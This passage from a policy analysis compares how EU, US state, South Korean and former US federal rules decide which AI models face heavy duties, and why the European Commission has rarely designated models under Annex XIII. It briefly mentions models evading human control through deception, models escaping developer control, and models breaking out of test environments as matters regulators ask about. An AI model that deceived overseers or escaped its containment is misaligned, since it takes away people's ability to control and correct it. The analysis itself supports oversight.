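Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028, when its framework duty begins, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the framework section of the Act, which includes the duty to follow its own framework, and describes any material deviations. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, so outside readers may never see how a threshold is defined, but the auditor gets the unredacted versions. An earlier text of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly set penalties of up to $1 million for a first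 violation and $3 million for later ones, and listed breaking one's own framework among the violations.

New York's amended law probably gives company thresholds similar force, because it closely follows California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the New York law caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

Under each of these laws, the company's threshold binds only large developers, and only for models above 10^26 operations. A smaller model does not come under these laws even if it crosses a company's autonomy threshold.

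### South Korea's two tiers

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its tier for the most powerful systems is the closest of these laws to a mixed test. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), from a Seoul law firm, lists three conditions in the decree that implements the Act:

1. the developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations in training;
2. the system applies cutting-edge AI technology;
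3. the system is likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights.

Companies that provide such systems must give the science ministry the results of their work to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They must also report on their risk management system. Shin & Kim's account describes the decree as it stood in February 2026. The government amended the decree on 20 July to fill in the details of changes to the Act, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

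Autonomy is not one of the three conditions, but a regulator could reasonably treat it as evidence for the second or third. An agent that can finish a week's work unaided is more plausibly "cutting-edge" than a chatbot that cannot. Because a system has to meet all three conditions, autonomy could help to keep a system above 10^26 operations in the tier, or its absence could help to exclude one, but it could never bring in a system below that threshold. Bringing in such systems is the main use of Annex XIII.

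The extra conditions seem to matter. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that the government believed no existing model, in Korea or abroad, met the criteria. If any model had passed 10^26 operations by then, the government must have relied on the other two conditions to exclude it. Jie contrasts Korea's technical thresholds with an EU approach based on how people use AI. This contrast holds for the AI Act's high-risk systems but leaves out its rules for general-purpose models, which also start from a compute threshold.

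Korea's real autonomy trigger is in another tier, for "high-impact AI". Shin & Kim define this as AI that may significantly affect, or pose risks to, life, physical safety or fundamental rights in particular areas, such as recruitment and loan screening. Jie describes it more narrowly, as fully automated systems that make decisions in critical sectors without human intervention. In January the government considered that no domestic service qualified, though level 4 vehicles, which can drive themselves in defined conditions without human help, might later. Lenders and employers already use software to help screen applicants, so the two accounts are easiest to reconcile if the government excludes systems in which a person makes the final decision.

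On that reading, autonomy does decide coverage, because adding or removing the human reviewer changes the legal position of an otherwise identical system. But coverage depends on the particular use, and the model behind it could be small and old. Providers of high-impact AI must also arrange for human intervention and supervision, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), so the duty addresses the same lack of human oversight that triggers it. A company that gave a person the final decision before launch might never enter the high-impact tier.

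### The 2023 executive order

The strongest counterexample, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, is no longer in force. It required companies to report to the US government on "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed, or could easily be modified to perform, very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make or use weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of vulnerabilities, and evading human control through deception.

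The third example made a form of autonomy part of the order's definition of covered models. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, and the European Commission takes the same approach to systemic risk. If companies had reported on the basis of this definition, a model's ability to evade control could have brought it within the rules, and Annex XIII would not have been the first provision of its kind.

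In practice, the order's reporting requirement depended on training compute. The order told the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions that would trigger reporting, and set temporary ones until the department did so. The temporary threshold was 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* identifies 10^26 as the figure Illinois later adopted. The temporary conditions still applied when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a general model trained with only 10^25 operations would not have triggered a report, even if it was alarmingly good at evading control.

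Even the definition covered only part of what Annex XIII means by autonomy. A model that followed instructions while working for a week would not have met the definition's third example, although it might have met the second if it could also find and exploit software flaws. Under the order, Commerce could have made a score on an autonomy test one of its technical conditions, but that would have been a general rule for all developers, whereas the Commission decides on one model at a time.

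### Where the claim holds and where it fails

The table covers laws enacted up to July 2026, when Illinois passed its own, and the revoked order.

| Law | What decides coverage | Could a change in autonomy alone change coverage? | Other roles for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | A Commission decision that weighs seven criteria | Yes, in a close case | The voluntary Code of Practice lists loss of control as a risk |
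| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; for most heavier duties, revenue above $500 million | No | Defines harms and incidents; company thresholds are binding |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California | No | Probably as in California, from 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | No | As in California, with company thresholds binding from 2028 and yearly audits |
| South Korea, high-performance AI | At least 10^26 operations, cutting-edge technology and wide impact on rights | Possibly, but only for systems above 10^26 | Could count as evidence of cutting-edge technology |
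| South Korea, high-impact AI | Sector and effect on people; in Jie's account, full automation | Yes, for a particular use | Providers must arrange human supervision |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Dangerous capabilities by definition; more than 10^26 operations in practice | By definition, yes; in practice, no | None beyond the definition |

Among these laws, Annex XIII is the only provision in force under which evidence of autonomy can move a model with too little training compute into the tier for the most powerful models. The 2023 order would be at least a partial exception if it were still in force, and South Korea's rules on high-impact AI would be another if the comparison were not limited to that tier.

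Even this version overstates the role of autonomy in the Annex. Autonomy is one part of one of the seven criteria and, as case 4 showed, may not be enough to outweigh weak general scores. It could also count outside the Annex, because a delegated act could include autonomy tests among the benchmarks for high-impact capabilities under Article 51(1)(a).

Under Annex XIII, no level of autonomy automatically creates new duties for a model's provider, because the Commission has discretion over whether to designate the model. California's incident rule, by contrast, applies automatically. If a frontier model escapes its developer's control and injures someone, the developer must report it within 15 days of finding out, even if no official has ever examined the model.

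## Why the Commission has made little use of the route

As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have designated any model under Annex XIII or published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires. An unsigned legal-database page from June 2026 claims that the Commission has designated three models, but the Commission's own announcements do not support this. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, mentions the AI Office's first enforcement actions but no designation. The database page may be using "designated" loosely for models above the compute threshold.

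The Commission could have designated a model without announcing it. A decision addressed to one company takes effect when the Commission notifies that company, and the Commission need not publish it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The lack of a published list of systemic-risk models is also weak evidence that there has been no designation. Article 52(6) sets no deadline for the first list, and the list is missing even though such models clearly exist, since the AI Office sent extra questions to their providers in August. Still, a first designation would probably have become known, because the provider could sue and the EU courts publish notices of new cases.

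### Few models need it

The compute presumption already covers most of the models that could match the most advanced ones. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models. That count is 18 months old, and the number is certainly higher now. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, with 90% confidence.

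A model needs designation only if it matches the most advanced models while using less than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and this gets harder as the leading models' training runs grow. If the best model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a rival could match it and stay below the threshold with training slightly more than twice as efficient. If the best model took 10^27 FLOP, the rival's training would have to be more than 100 times as efficient.

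The closest candidate so far was probably R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, V3, which it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active at a time. The formula in the Commission's guidelines puts V3's training compute at 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models, on mathematics, coding and reasoning. But the rules for general-purpose models did not apply until that August, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and advanced the state of the art again.

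*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why a legislator might choose this design. Training compute tends to rise with capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and they cannot easily cut it without weakening the model. Outsiders can also verify it, at least in principle. The paper recommends compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and argues that compute alone should not determine which safeguards a developer needs.

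Under the AI Act, a model whose training compute crosses the threshold faces the heavier duties by default. A low threshold misses few strong models but also subjects many weaker ones to those duties. The Commission has kept the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations while the leading developers' training runs have grown, which has reduced its need to designate models under Annex XIII.

### The AI Office and the panel started late

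The Commission could have designated a model on its own initiative from 2 August 2025, when Chapter V began to apply. But it could not use its formal powers to demand information or evaluate models until 2 August 2026, and the scientific panel did not exist for most of the year between those dates.

The Commission adopted the rules for setting up the panel in March 2025. Its call for experts closed around the end of September and drew hundreds of applicants, according to Zenner's *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, reports that the member states had insisted on national quotas. Each state would have at least one expert, and 80% of the members (48 of 60) would come from the EU and four associated countries. Zenner feared that the quotas would produce a panel of generalists, when the work required people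 who had tested advanced models themselves.

The Commission appointed the panel's members eight months after the call closed. The panel had held its first meeting by the end of July, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, and first met in person on 23 November. At that meeting it was still deciding the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The Commission's account of the meeting does not mention classifying models, which is part of the panel's remit according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*.

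This timetable fully explains why no alert led to a designation before August 2026. It is a weaker explanation for the months since then, because the AI Office sent its first information requests within about three weeks of gaining its powers and could have started work on a designation just as quickly. The new powers help less with Annex XIII than with other work, because the strongest apply only after a model has been classified.

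### The Commission put other work first

The most direct evidence of the Commission's intentions comes from the news service MLex. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported in February on an internal document that set out the year's plans for secondary legislation, the detailed rules that put a law into practice. The priorities were:

- procedural rules for general-purpose models;
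- regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out AI systems under supervision;
- the AI Office's role in market surveillance.

The items the Commission had de-prioritised included the criteria for designating a model with systemic risk and a method for estimating energy consumption.

Later events fit the report. The Commission adopted procedural rules for general-purpose models, which took effect in August, but does not appear to have adopted any rules on designation. However, the document concerned legislation, not individual cases, and the Commission can designate a model under the seven existing criteria without new rules. The postponement made a first case harder, because the AI Office would have to develop and defend a method of measurement while investigating the model.

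Since August, the AI Office has concentrated on models that are already in the upper tier and on companies that have not met the basic duties. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. The panel contributed questions to these requests.

The Commission's critics want more enforcement, but mostly against the same companies. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. In November, The Future Society and two other advocacy groups published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by researchers including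 Stuart Russell. Uuk summarises its requests as full enforcement, the capacity to check providers' claims, and an international board for AI stability, which do not include designating more models.

### Providers hold much of the evidence

To designate a model, the Commission needs facts about its size, data, training and users, which the provider usually holds. In March 2026, an AI Office official said larger providers had been hesitant to share information, even the summary of training data that the Act already required (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Providers that hesitate to share a mandatory document are unlikely to volunteer test results that could bring them heavier duties.

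The same official said some smaller providers had been forthcoming. This weakens the explanation somewhat, because a company that trains a strong model on little compute is more likely to be small. The AI Office can also test an open-weight model without its developer's help. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser.

Missing data also affect the compute presumption, but it still works to some extent. The open letter objects that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and calls for the EU to verify their compute use and evaluation results. Most leading providers have nevertheless accepted that their models belong in the upper tier, and the Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice and are implementing it. Designation is different because a provider gains nothing by helping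 the Commission designate its model.

Lack of data is an obstacle to designating models under Annex XIII, but it may not yet have prevented a designation. There is no public evidence that the AI Office has opened an Annex XIII case and dropped it for this reason.

### Political pressure

The Commission has spent much of the past year simplifying its digital laws, and its relations with American AI companies are tense. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) suggested that the new enforcement powers could worsen those relations. An official who wanted to avoid a dispute with Washington would have reason not to use an optional power.

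The Digital Omnibus simplified the Act but did not weaken its rules for general-purpose models. It also added prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools elsewhere in the Act, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out. The Commission's power to fine model providers began on schedule, a week after the Omnibus took effect.

The Commission has not avoided American companies either. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over the Grok chatbot, and on 31 August it designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act. The Brussels Times' *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers* (2026) reports that the Commission has designated 28 services under that law.

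The comparison has limits, because OpenAI had itself declared more users than the Digital Services Act's threshold, which left the Commission little choice. Under Annex XIII, the Commission would have to choose which model to designate and what evidence to use, and it could not tell an angry government that the law had required the designation. Political caution could therefore affect decisions under Annex XIII more than those under the Digital Services Act.

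American pressure does not explain the absence of designations well, since the leading American models are already in the systemic-risk tier because of their compute. A company that matched them on a small training budget could just as well be Chinese or European. If it were European, the stronger pressure might come from inside the EU, as the Commission would be imposing new duties on a successful local company while promising lighter regulation. No published evidence shows that either kind of pressure has stopped a designation.

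### Which explanations have the most support

The best-supported explanation is that the Commission has had little need to use the route. This applies to the whole period since August 2025, and it would still apply if the AI Office had all the staff, data and political backing it wanted.

| Explanation | Support | Main weakness | What would change the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few models need the route | Strong | Outsiders cannot see which models the AI Office has examined | Independent tests in which a model below 10^25 FLOP matches the current leaders |
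| Late start | Strong up to August 2026, weaker since | The Commission could act on its own initiative from August 2025 | A year of full operation without any alert or designation |
| Other work came first | Moderate | The MLex report concerns new rules, not individual cases | Designation criteria appearing among the Commission's priorities for 2027 |
| Providers hold the evidence | Moderate | The AI Office can test many models without the provider's help | Proof that the AI Office dropped a case for lack of data |
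| Political pressure | Weak | The Commission has acted against American companies under other powers | Documents showing that officials held back a designation for political reasons |

These explanations reinforce each other. Few models needed the criteria, so the Commission had less reason to work on them early, and without detailed criteria a first case would take more staff time than most other enforcement work.

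### What could make the route more important

The Commission can raise the compute threshold by delegated act. Kumar and Manning forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, so raising the threshold tenfold, to that level, would remove slightly more than half of the expected models from the presumption. Most of the removed models would be far behind the leaders by then and would not meet the equivalence test. The Commission could use Annex XIII to designate the few that did.

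A threshold that rose with the largest training run would have a similar effect. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would be covered if the presumption applied only to models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. Such a threshold would be closer to the Act's idea of "the most advanced" models, but an unusually efficient model would more often fall just below it.

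More efficient training does little by itself to create candidates for designation, because the capability bar rises as the best models improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months. A level that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take 10^25 in about 27 months. If the best score on Epoch's capabilities index kept rising by 1.3 points a month, the bar would be about 35 points higher by then, and the model trained with less compute would fall far short of it. Efficiency gains create candidates only when one developer becomes much more efficient than the others, or copies a leading model's abilities through distillation.

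The 10^25 FLOP threshold does not count the computing that customers use to run a finished model. A cheap model can benefit more from this computing than an expensive one. In the earlier example of parallel copies, a model that solved a task 20% of the time had about an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. If those ten attempts cost as much as one by a leading model that succeeds 60% of the time, the cheaper model is more likely to solve the task for the same money.

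The Commission would have to decide which comparison to use. Annex XIII's reference to scalability supports comparing the models at equal cost, at least as part of the evidence. But the result would hold only for tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the leading model would regain its advantage if the customer could pay for many attempts by either model.

The Commission could also use Annex XIII if providers' compute declarations proved unreliable. Suppose a company reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that performs as well as the leading ones, and the AI Office suspects that the true figure is higher. To prove that, it would have to reconstruct the training run from the company's records. The AI Office could instead test the model and designate it on its capabilities.

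### Planned rules

The Commission does not appear to have announced a delegated act on Annex XIII or guidelines on how it would apply the criteria. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* notes that the Commission's July 2025 guidelines give some indicative criteria, but no exhaustive list or methodology for determining systemic risk. On AI agents, the Commission says only that it will consider developing strategies if needed.

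The advisory bodies could raise the subject. At the November meeting, the AI Office invited panel members to propose topics for future work, and a method for comparing models would suit their expertise. According to Uuk, the Advisory Forum, which represents companies, researchers and civil society, discussed that month whether to advise on AI agents.

Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, so one adopted on 1 March 2027 could not normally enter into force before June unless both said earlier that they had no objection.
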